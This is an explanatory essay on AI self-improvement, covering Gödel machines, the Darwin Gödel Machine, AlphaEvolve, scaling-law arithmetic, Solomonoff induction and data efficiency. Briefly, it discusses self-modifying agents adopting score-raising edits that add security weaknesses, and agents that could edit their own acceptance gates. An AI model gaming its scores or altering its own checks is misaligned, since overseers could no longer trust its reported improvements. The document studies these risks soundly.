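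Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. This is why Schmidhuber can prove that every rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the goal. A system that accepted every small improvement might settle on a design that rules out much larger ones.

Because the machine must prove that a change is useful before making it, it would have to ignore some useful changes even with unlimited computing power. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited computing power, the machine also misses changes whose proofs are too long to find. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but could not prove useful, so Schmidhuber's reply that people cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either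 is unconvincing.

To prove that new code will forecast rain more accurately, the machine also needs axioms about the weather. If those axioms are wrong, the machine can produce a valid proof and still end up with worse forecasts.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so they test the changes instead. Their system is a coding agent made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent rewrites only this code and leaves the model unchanged.

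A run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system gives more promising copies longer tests.

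Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. The run on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, took about two weeks, and the share of bugs the best agent fixed rose from 20 to 50 per cent on a subset of the tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The second gain is nearly a third smaller, as one would expect when a system picks its best agent using a small sample.

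Most of the useful changes were practical, such as having the agent view only selected lines of a file, or make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Making several attempts takes more computation, so not all of the gain came from efficiency. The changes also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

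Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the edits, but agents that had already improved kept finding further gains. This is small-scale evidence for Good's fourth step, although the frozen model limited what the agents could do, and they could not change the rules for selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would continue to improve. Newer models have since saturated SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so a score of 50 per cent is no longer high.

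Later systems changed the selection rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, lets the system edit the procedure that produces its modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in several domains to this approach. In Yampolskiy's terms, such a system comes closer to improving its own ability to improve, but it still needs a way to score the results.

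AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves algorithms by testing proposed changes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores any new version. Gemini language models read earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. A fast model generates many candidates, and a stronger one occasionally contributes better ideas. The system runs each new program, scores it and stores the promising ones as material for the next round.

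Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. That saves only 2 per cent, but the saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly, to blocks within blocks. Eight levels of blocks, enough for matrices with 65,536 rows, save about 15 per cent of the multiplications.

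Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model it uses. This is a feedback loop, although people chose the problem and wrote the evaluation function.

An AI can also use ordinary test scores to guide a search and prove only the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an attempt to lower the upper bound on the exponent that governs how the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote an optimization program, which took about five hours on one graphics processor to produce each new bound. A separate program then recalculated the best result in exact fractions, rounding every logarithm in the direction that kept the bound valid.

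All these systems depend on an automatic check, so Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the check is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work as the least.

### How much speed is available

How much an AI can speed up a program depends heavily on the starting code. *SEDIMA* (2026) tested an evolutionary search method with five language models on AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs. The models made the code for two-dimensional convolution 54 to 185 times faster, but they sped up one-dimensional convolution, which is nearly the same mathematical operation, by only 4 to 14 per cent. The starting code for two-dimensional convolution was presumably much further from the best possible version. The models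 made a program for the lasso, a standard method of fitting predictive models, 14 to 64 per cent faster, but none of them improved a program for two-dimensional affine transforms.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. By the company's own measurements, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

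Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparison between models more informative. A 52-fold speed-up means that at least 98 per cent of the original running time was avoidable. Code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can at most double in speed, unless a rewrite reduces the amount of arithmetic. Speeding up one part of a process also leaves the other parts taking as long as before. If the slow code accounts for 90 per cent of the total time, making it 52 times faster makes the whole process about 8.5 times faster.

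The test shows that AI systems have become much better at finding waste in code, but not that their developers' own training code contains this much waste, or that a system could repeat the gain once it had removed the waste.

### From speed to prediction error

Suppose that a developer nevertheless made all its training 52 times faster and used the time saved to train a larger model on the same text. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the model could have 52 times as many parameters. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much its predictions would improve. The part of the loss due to limited size would fall to 52^−0.339, or 26 per cent, of its previous value. For Chinchilla, the total loss would fall by about 3 per cent, from 1.921 to 1.858 nats per token.

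The loss falls further if the amount of text can grow with the model. When a developer balances model size and text, both reducible terms shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a + b)), where C is the computation used for training. The value of ab/(a + b) is 0.155 with the published constants and 0.178 with the 2024 refit. Using 52 times as much computation would then remove 46 or 51 per cent of the reducible error, respectively, but would require roughly seven to nine times as much text.

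The table shows how far Chinchilla's loss would fall, in nats per token.

| Training speed-up | Same text, fit of 2022 | Same text, refit of 2024 | More text, fit of 2022 | More text, refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| 52 times | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.104 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 times | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.149 | 0.111 |
| Without limit | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.228 | 0.157 |

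With the same text, the 52-fold speed-up provides about three quarters of the gain possible with an infinitely large model. Increasing the speed-up from 52-fold to 1,000-fold adds only 0.013 or 0.014 nats.

The figures depend on the formula holding for models far larger than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and on the hardware having enough memory for them. They also exclude any gains from changing the training method, as Kim and colleagues did, or from letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

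### Why small errors matter in long tasks

A 3 per cent lower loss can greatly raise the probability a model gives to a long passage, because the loss is an average per token and log losses add up along a text. A reduction of 0.06 nats per token comes to 6 nats over 100 tokens, which raises the probability of that exact passage by a factor of e^6, or about 400. This factor overstates the practical benefit, since most tasks have many acceptable answers.

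The same compounding affects success rates. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that errs on 2 per cent of steps succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 37 per cent.

A small improvement in average loss can also come from a large improvement on a few important tokens. If only one token in 50 is difficult and the whole improvement of 0.06 nats comes from those tokens, the loss on each falls by 3 nats, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 20. A model that gave the right answer a 4 per cent chance would now give it 80 per cent. The same average improvement spread evenly over easy tokens would have very little effect on the task. We therefore cannot use a compute exponent to determine how much more a system will be able to do.

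### When a system makes itself worse

Every rewrite discussed so far has had to pass a proof or a test. An agent that relies on its own judgement instead can choose a rewrite that harms it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless for an agent that foresees the consequences of each change and judges them by its current goals. But the proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best action.

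Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption. In their model, the agent gains between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. At the start, its choices are worth at most ε less than the best possible ones. Each choice includes which version of itself will act next. After t steps, the expected loss of future value can be as large as

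min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

This happens because the agent discounts future losses, so at step 1 a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) of its full size. An agent whose choices can be wrong by ε at step 1 may therefore accept a change that causes a loss of ε/γ^(t−1), measured at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the value the agent could have obtained from then on.

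Tětek and colleagues show that if the same agent optimizes perfectly but its probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.01, it can lose up to 1.65 units of future value. The initial loss is larger, but it does not grow over time, because the agent never adopts a change it believes is harmful, and its beliefs are nearly correct.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and nobody can correct it. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed a milder version of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed its archive, so that the system always built on its latest working version, one poor edit made later improvements harder to achieve. With the archive, the system could return to older versions or work through a temporary drop in performance. The line of agents that led to the best result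 on SWE-bench included two such drops.

An archive of earlier versions helps only if the test reveals the damage an edit has done. Zhang and colleagues warn that edits chosen solely for benchmark scores could introduce security weaknesses or unwanted behaviour. If such an edit also raises the score, the selection rule will favour the edited version as a parent for later ones.

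## Improving the assumptions a system starts from

A system can prove or test that new code is faster, but Benthall argues that it can find a better prior only by luck. A prior is better if it gives more probability to the process that generates the data, or to something close to it. Several theorems support Benthall's claim more firmly than his own argument does, but they concern a much more general kind of prediction than most real systems need.

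### No assumption is best everywhere

Suppose a forecaster has watched the weather for two days and has to predict the third. If all eight possible sequences of wet and dry days are equally likely, the chance of rain on the third day is one half whatever happened on the first two, so every forecasting rule is right half the time on average. The general version is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely summarizes it as meaning that no learning algorithm does better on average than any other if any function at all could have generated the data. Assuming that weather persists improves forecasts where wet and dry spells are long, but worsens them where wet and dry days alternate. There is therefore no reason to expect a system to predict better after revising its assumptions without evidence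 about its world.

However, treating all worlds as equally likely is a prior too, and an extreme one. A forecaster who held it would still put the chance of rain at 50 per cent after a thousand rainy days in a row. If some worlds are more likely than others, some assumptions are better than others, and past data can help show which.

### A prior that covers every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for every environment that a computer could simulate. The data are a string of bits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) could run. The method has three steps:

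1. Give each program of l bits a weight of 2^−l, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that output 1 next. Their share of the total is the probability that the next bit is 1.

After a long run of alternating zeros and ones, a short program that alternates forever has far more weight than a program that lists the observed bits and then does something else. Programs can also represent partly random environments, because a program can contain a list of random outcomes.

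The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it or, if it involves chance, computes its probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's total squared error is finite for any such environment, a result that *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives as the main reason for the method's importance. In symbols:

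total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The error at each step is the difference between the method's probability for the next bit and the true probability. The total covers infinitely many future steps.

The bound follows from the weight of the true environment, which is about 2^−K. The method therefore gives any sequence at least 2^−K times its true probability, so its total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities by at most K × ln 2 nats, the figure in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011). For each bit, the squared difference between the method's forecast and the true probability is at most half the expected excess log loss, which explains the factor of one half in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015).

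For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347, and the total excess log loss is at most 693 nats. A squared error of 347 is equivalent to about 347 completely wrong predictions, 1,386 off by 0.5, or 34,700 off by 0.1. Over a billion predictions, the excess log loss would average less than a millionth of a nat per prediction. A system that used this prior would therefore have very little to gain in the long run from a better one.

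The bound does not show when the errors will occur, and it is uninformative for short sequences, since 300 predictions could not produce a total squared error of 347 anyway. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The bound covers only the distance from the true probabilities, so any irreducible error is additional. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be large, and every extra 1,000 bits adds 347 to the bound.

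The guarantee is also much weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits can be anything. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) describes an earlier proof that the method's error on the repeated bits goes to zero. But the paper's bound on the total squared error for such patterns grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows only in proportion to K.

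Above all, no computer can carry out the method. That would require determining which programs will eventually print another bit and which will run forever without printing one, and no algorithm can decide this in every case. Levin search can approximate the method, but for a 1,000-bit program it could multiply the running time by about 10^301.

### Why a general predictor has to be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg investigated whether a simple, computable method could replace Solomonoff's. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it gets every bit right from some point on, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data. He proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence with complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

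The proof is short:

1. Take any computable predictor p. Write a second program that runs p, outputs the opposite of p's first prediction, gives that bit to p, outputs the opposite of the next prediction, and so on.
2. The predictor p gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
3. The second program consists of p and a few extra instructions. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than p.
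4. If p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p's complexity cannot be much below n.

Suppose p predicts 0 at first and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. The second program then outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., a very simple sequence. Predicting with probabilities does not help p, because the second program can estimate them and output the less likely bit. This gives another proof that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. If a program could carry it out, a second program could keep the first program's error at one half or more on every bit, and the total error would exceed any bound.

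Legg also showed that his limit is nearly exact by constructing a predictor only slightly more complex than n that learns every sequence up to that complexity. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have produced enough output, then predicts using one whose output matches the data. For n = 1,000, storing this number takes about 1,000 bits. No program can calculate the number for every n, because such a program would give a simple predictor for arbitrarily complex sequences, which Legg's theorem rules out.

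The theorem also limits what a Gödel machine could prove about its own rewrites. Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has some number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. A proof that new code can learn every sequence up to complexity n would also prove that the code has a complexity of about n. When n is well above L, the machine therefore cannot find such a proof, even if the code can learn all those sequences.

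But a predictor has to be complex only if it must handle every sequence. A program that always predicts 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, although the sequence is much more complex than the program. Legg's proof uses a sequence built from the predictor's own output to make its predictions wrong. The weather does not depend on the forecast in this way, so his theorem does not show that a good weather forecaster has to be complex.

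### What a program can gain without input

A program running without input gains almost no algorithmic information. If a function f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Anyone who has the shortest descriptions of x and f can compute the result, so the result cannot need a much longer description. The same applies to a program that rewrites itself, because its state after t steps follows from its initial state and the number t. Writing down t takes at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + 1 bits. After 10^30 steps of self-modification, the program's complexity can therefore have risen by no more than about 114 bits plus a constant.

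Together with Legg's theorem, this makes Benthall's claim precise. A closed program of complexity K cannot, in any feasible time, turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity far above K. The bound rises with t, but so slowly that a gain of 1,000 bits would take more than 10^290 steps, ignoring the constant.

This limit need not contradict the mathematician John von Neumann's view that machines above a critical size could build machines more complex than themselves. His machines picked up parts from their surroundings, and Zhang and colleagues quote him as saying that by complexity he meant a machine's "potentiality to do things". A machine can become able to do much more while the length of its shortest description hardly changes, so whether a closed program can become a much better predictor in practice depends on how much it can do with the information it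 already has.

### Learning a prior from old records

A system can learn good starting assumptions for a new problem from records of old ones. In the earlier rain example, the forecaster gave a wet spell a probability of 0.2. Suppose it gives this estimate the same weight as five past spells, one of them wet, and then reads records of 20 more, 12 of them wet. That makes 13 wet spells out of 25, so it gives the next spell a starting probability of 0.52 of being wet. After two rainy days, it forecasts rain with a probability of 74 per cent instead of 62. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayes, because the forecaster has one prior for the current spell and another for how common wet spells are.

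By Benthall's definition, the forecaster has only updated on data, and the upper prior was still a guess. But the forecaster now has better assumptions about the new spell before it observes any of it, and it needed no new data if the file was already in its memory. The original guess also matters less as the file grows. With 2,000 past spells instead of 20, the weight of the original five would be negligible.

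*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a counterpart to this in Solomonoff's theory. It bounds the errors a predictor will still make after seeing some data. The bounds depend roughly on the complexity of the environment given that data, with a correction term. If an environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and the data supply 900 of them, the remaining squared error is at most around 35, plus the correction, compared with a bound of 347 at the start.

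Machine learning researchers already automate much of this work. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists several methods. In meta-learning, a system practises on many tasks to find initial weights, update rules or inductive biases that suit new tasks. Neural architecture search tries different ways of wiring a network and keeps those that score well. Population-based training adjusts the weights and training settings of many models at once. All three methods choose inductive biases by their results rather than by chance.

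Zhang and colleagues nevertheless put architecture search at the middle level of Yampolskiy's scale, where returns diminish, because the search works within a framework that someone else fixed. These methods also depend on new tasks resembling old ones. If the climate changes and wet spells become rare, the forecaster that starts at 0.52 will do worse than one that didn't use the file.

### Learning from computation alone

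AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure both have short descriptions, so the trained network contains little more algorithmic information than those descriptions. Yet its weights take up megabytes, and it plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the fact that Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of algorithmic information, assumes unlimited computing power. An observer with unlimited time could work out the best move in any position from the rules. A player with limited computing power needs to know about openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces, and AlphaZero acquired this knowledge through computation alone.

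Finzi and colleagues measure such knowledge by setting a time limit and considering every program that can assign probabilities to the data within it. They choose the one with the lowest sum of program length and expected log loss on the data, both measured in bits. The chosen program's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that time limit can use. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. Since nobody can search all programs, they train neural networks. One of their two estimates of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss.

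Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so a rule takes only eight bits to write down. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

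| Rule | What still looked random | Structure learned | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Little | Little | Quickly reached its best value |
| 30 | As much as possible | Almost none | Did not improve |
| 54 | A moderate amount | A lot | Kept falling with more computing |

The three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 gave an observer with limited computing power much to learn. Models that predicted its final row directly seem to have learned shortcuts, such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because the model had learned the eight-bit rule itself. The amount of structure a system needs to learn therefore depends on how much it can compute.

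Another experiment trained models on chess games that people had played online. One group read each game as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another read the same games with the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to infer how the players reached the position. The models trained on it ended with a higher loss but had learned more structure. They were about as good as the first group at chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead, so changing the order gave them more useful assumptions for a new task.

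Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, but that this structure may not help with a particular task. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules determine the consequences of every move. If two climate models fit all the existing records equally well, no amount of computation on those records can show which is right. This limit is related to the data processing inequality in information theory.

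In Benthall's table, AlphaZero's progress would count as more accurate calculation, because the program worked out the consequences of rules it already had. But its trained weights then serve as a prior for positions it has never seen. For systems with limited computing power, improving a prior is therefore hard to distinguish from improving a calculation.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

Good predictions do not guarantee good assumptions. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

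They then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. After further training on a small number of true forces, the model predicted the remaining forces poorly. They gave it more training, on forces from 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search produced a different, physically meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the mass of a single body. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

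The game of Othello tests more directly whether training on past data improves a model's assumptions. Two different series of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the state of the board should treat them alike when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues scored this tendency from 0 to 1. For the transformer, the type of network used in most language models, training on 20 million games left the score at 0.70. A second score, for treating different boards differently, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained models tended to lump together boards that allow the same legal moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. The transformer improved more on a simpler problem, tracking a position on a line with five places, where its first score rose from 0.27 to 0.48.

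Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours. They gave their models continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, a model given many earlier positions learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of gravitational forces.

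These changes are general assumptions about space and time, and none of them contains the law of gravity. Such small changes had a large effect, which suggests that a system could gain a lot by revising its inductive bias. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the law they wanted the model to find. They chose the short window because, in Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions determine the next one. A system that judged its revisions by accuracy on orbits might never look for a better design, because the original already scored above 0.9999.

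### When revisions undermine learning

Wang and colleagues examine a related danger, which they call the utility–learning tension. A self-modifying agent accepts a change that raises some measure of success on its limited data. But the same change can make the agent so flexible that it can no longer generalize from that data to new cases.

In one example, an agent sorts points on a line into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten adjustable coefficients, enough to reproduce any labelling of ten points, even one decided by coin flips, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence about the eleventh. If the agent raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score, every step looks like progress. But without a cap on the degree, the agent can always become flexible enough to fit whatever data it has.

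The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 9 on a line, it is 10. Wang and colleagues consider all the predictors an agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that if the VC dimension of this collection is finite, and only then, the agent keeps a guarantee that, with enough examples, its error will come close to the best the collection can achieve, whatever process generates the examples.

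This is a worst-case result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict, partly because their inductive biases suit real data. Their proof that an agent will destroy its ability to learn also assumes that the agent values flexibility for its own sake. An agent without that preference may or may not cross the boundary. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to safety training. Human corrections are also a limited set of examples, and an agent that keeps making itself more flexible may stop generalizing from them.

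As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates. The new version must make clearly fewer errors on separate validation data, and it must stay within a family of predictors whose flexibility the designers capped in advance, based on the amount of training data. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a chosen margin. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the best achievable error is 10 per cent and the margin is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The protection fails if the agent can also edit the gates, a problem Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved.

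The first gate needs a lot of validation data. The improvement on the validation set must exceed the margin by twice a sampling error of roughly √((V + ln(1/δ))/n), where V is the cap on the VC dimension, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted risk of a misleading sample. With V = 100, δ = 0.05 and the formula's unstated constant set to 1, an agent with 10,000 examples could accept only changes that cut its measured error by more than 20 percentage points plus the margin. With a million examples, the requirement falls to 2 points plus the margin.

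## Learning more from existing data and collecting new data

*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a bold claim about how much can be learned from very little data. In the story, certain stars start to flicker, and people on Earth recognize the pattern as a picture, which arrives at one bit per second over about a month and a half. A second picture comes ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then, physicists have worked out that the pictures show objects moving in a five-dimensional space, and they have a good but incomplete set of equations for the motion. Yudkowsky claims that in our own world, an ideal reasoner that saw three webcam frames of a falling apple would already be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even if it still preferred Newton's simpler theory.

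Yudkowsky grants that a finite amount of data can reveal only a limited amount. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit that repeats earlier ones or is unrelated to the question rules out nothing. He argues that people come nowhere near this limit. The first picture in the story contains about 4 million bits, enough in principle to single out one possibility among 2^4,000,000. A photograph can contain as many bits, while a program for the equations of general relativity might need only a few thousand.

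In 2023 a physicist who writes under the name titotal replied that such totals are misleading because successive frames mostly repeat each other. The first few frames could show that there are objects, that they occupy three dimensions and that the apple speeds up as it falls, but another thousand would add very little. The same happens in the story, where the fourth picture adds almost nothing and the next three look much as the physicists expect.

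Titotal also argues that the video would not single out Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's. An apple speeds up in the same way inside an accelerating rocket, or in a world where things just move downwards. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. The pull between two apples would be direct evidence for his theory, but it is far too weak to film. Two 100-gram apples 50 centimetres apart accelerate towards each other at 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared, so in a one-second drop each moves sideways by less than the width of an atom. Titotal's figure for this acceleration is about ten times too low, but the error doesn't affect the argument. A light breeze would push the apples several billion times harder than they pull on each other, by titotal's estimate of the wind.

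The disagreement is partly about what it means to consider a hypothesis. Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives some weight to every computable theory before receiving any data, so it "considers" general relativity before the first frame. It is harder to determine whether the frames could raise that theory's probability relative to its rivals.

### When data cannot separate two theories

A theory is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would distinguish it from every rival. If two theories give the same probability to everything a system can observe, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same likelihood, so the ratio between the weights never changes. Suppose a program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than one for Newton's theory. General relativity then starts with 2^100 times less weight, and that ratio stays the same for as long as both theories fit the data equally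 well.

Strictly speaking, the two theories do make different predictions about an apple. Near the Earth's surface the difference is around one part in 10^9. Suppose a webcam measures the fall to one part in 10^3 per frame. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so reducing it to the size of the effect takes

(10^−3 / 10^−9)² = 10^12 frames

At 30 frames a second, that is about 1,000 years of video of falling apples. Even then, the difference would be only one standard error, which chance often produces. Reaching five standard errors, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics, would take 25 times as much video.

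If the errors follow a normal distribution, each frame is expected to provide only 5 × 10^−13 nats of evidence for the correct theory, which is the squared difference divided by twice the squared error. An observer who starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against general relativity needs 6.9 nats to reach even odds, or about 15,000 years of video. This is far less evidence than the limit of one bit per bit of data allows.

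These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the lens stretches the picture by one part in a million, it shifts every frame in the same way, so averaging cannot remove the shift, which is a thousand times larger than the effect. The observer also has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same video. A correction that stays constant throughout the fall would only change that estimate by one part in a billion, so the observer could not recognize it as a correction.

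This doesn't make forecasts about apples worse, because if two theories differ by less than the noise, a system can use either one and score equally well. The choice matters when the system applies the theory under other conditions. For example, relativity makes clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. A system that had learned only from apples would have no reason to expect the clocks to differ, however carefully it had studied the apples.

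A better experiment can help far more than a longer video. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between objects with a torsion balance, a rod hanging from a thin wire that twists under very small forces. He used lead balls of nearly 160 kilograms and shielded the apparatus from draughts. At 20 centimetres, such a ball produces about 10,000 times the acceleration that one apple produces in another at 50 centimetres. The number of measurements needed falls with the square of the effect, so the stronger pull alone reduces the number of video frames needed by a factor of about a hundred million.

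Yudkowsky's story ends with people breaking into the aliens' computer network and reading their physics papers. The people learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, but they still depend on somebody having performed them.

### Getting more out of the same text

Language models have much more left to learn from their data than an observer who has watched thousands of apples fall. Developers measure this room for improvement by data efficiency, which is how many times more text a reference method would need to reach the same loss as the method being tested.

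Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that, for the largest models, the best penalty on large parameter values was about 30 times the usual one. With the penalty alone, a model of 1.4 billion parameters matched what the standard method would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text. Averaging five such models raised this to 3.75 times. Letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit would raise it to 5.17 times, though that figure comes from extrapolating one fitted curve and then fitting another to the results.

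At that extrapolated limit, the loss is 3.17 nats, compared with 3.75 for the standard method. The fitted loss with unlimited text is about 1.9 nats, so learning better from the same text would remove nearly a third of the gap between the standard method and unlimited text.

In a practical test, Kim and colleagues also trained eight copies of an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full set of 73 billion tokens with standard settings. The comparison somewhat favours the eight copies, because nobody had tuned the settings for the larger run in the same way.

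Later results came from the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest that allows almost unlimited computing but only 100 million tokens of web text. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a post by Q Labs, which runs the contest, reported in March that an average of several models had reached a data efficiency of 10 within a few weeks. The models had 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 per token of text.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, took this further with a method in three parts:

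1. They train a model in short cycles of two passes through the text. Each cycle starts with large adjustments to the parameters, which push the model somewhere new, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. They save a copy at the end of every cycle.
2. After the first few cycles, each new copy learns from the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token, as well as from the text itself.
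3. They average the predictions of all the copies, giving more weight to those that most improve the average on a small set of text that none of them trained on.

Mandal and colleagues ran 64 cycles from each of two starting points, which produced 128 copies of the model in 256 passes through the text. The loss was 3.003 nats, compared with 3.048 for eight models trained separately with the same number of passes. They present the method as a rough version of Solomonoff's idea, because it averages many explanations of the data instead of perfecting one.

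| Method | Training text | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 200 million tokens | 2.1 |
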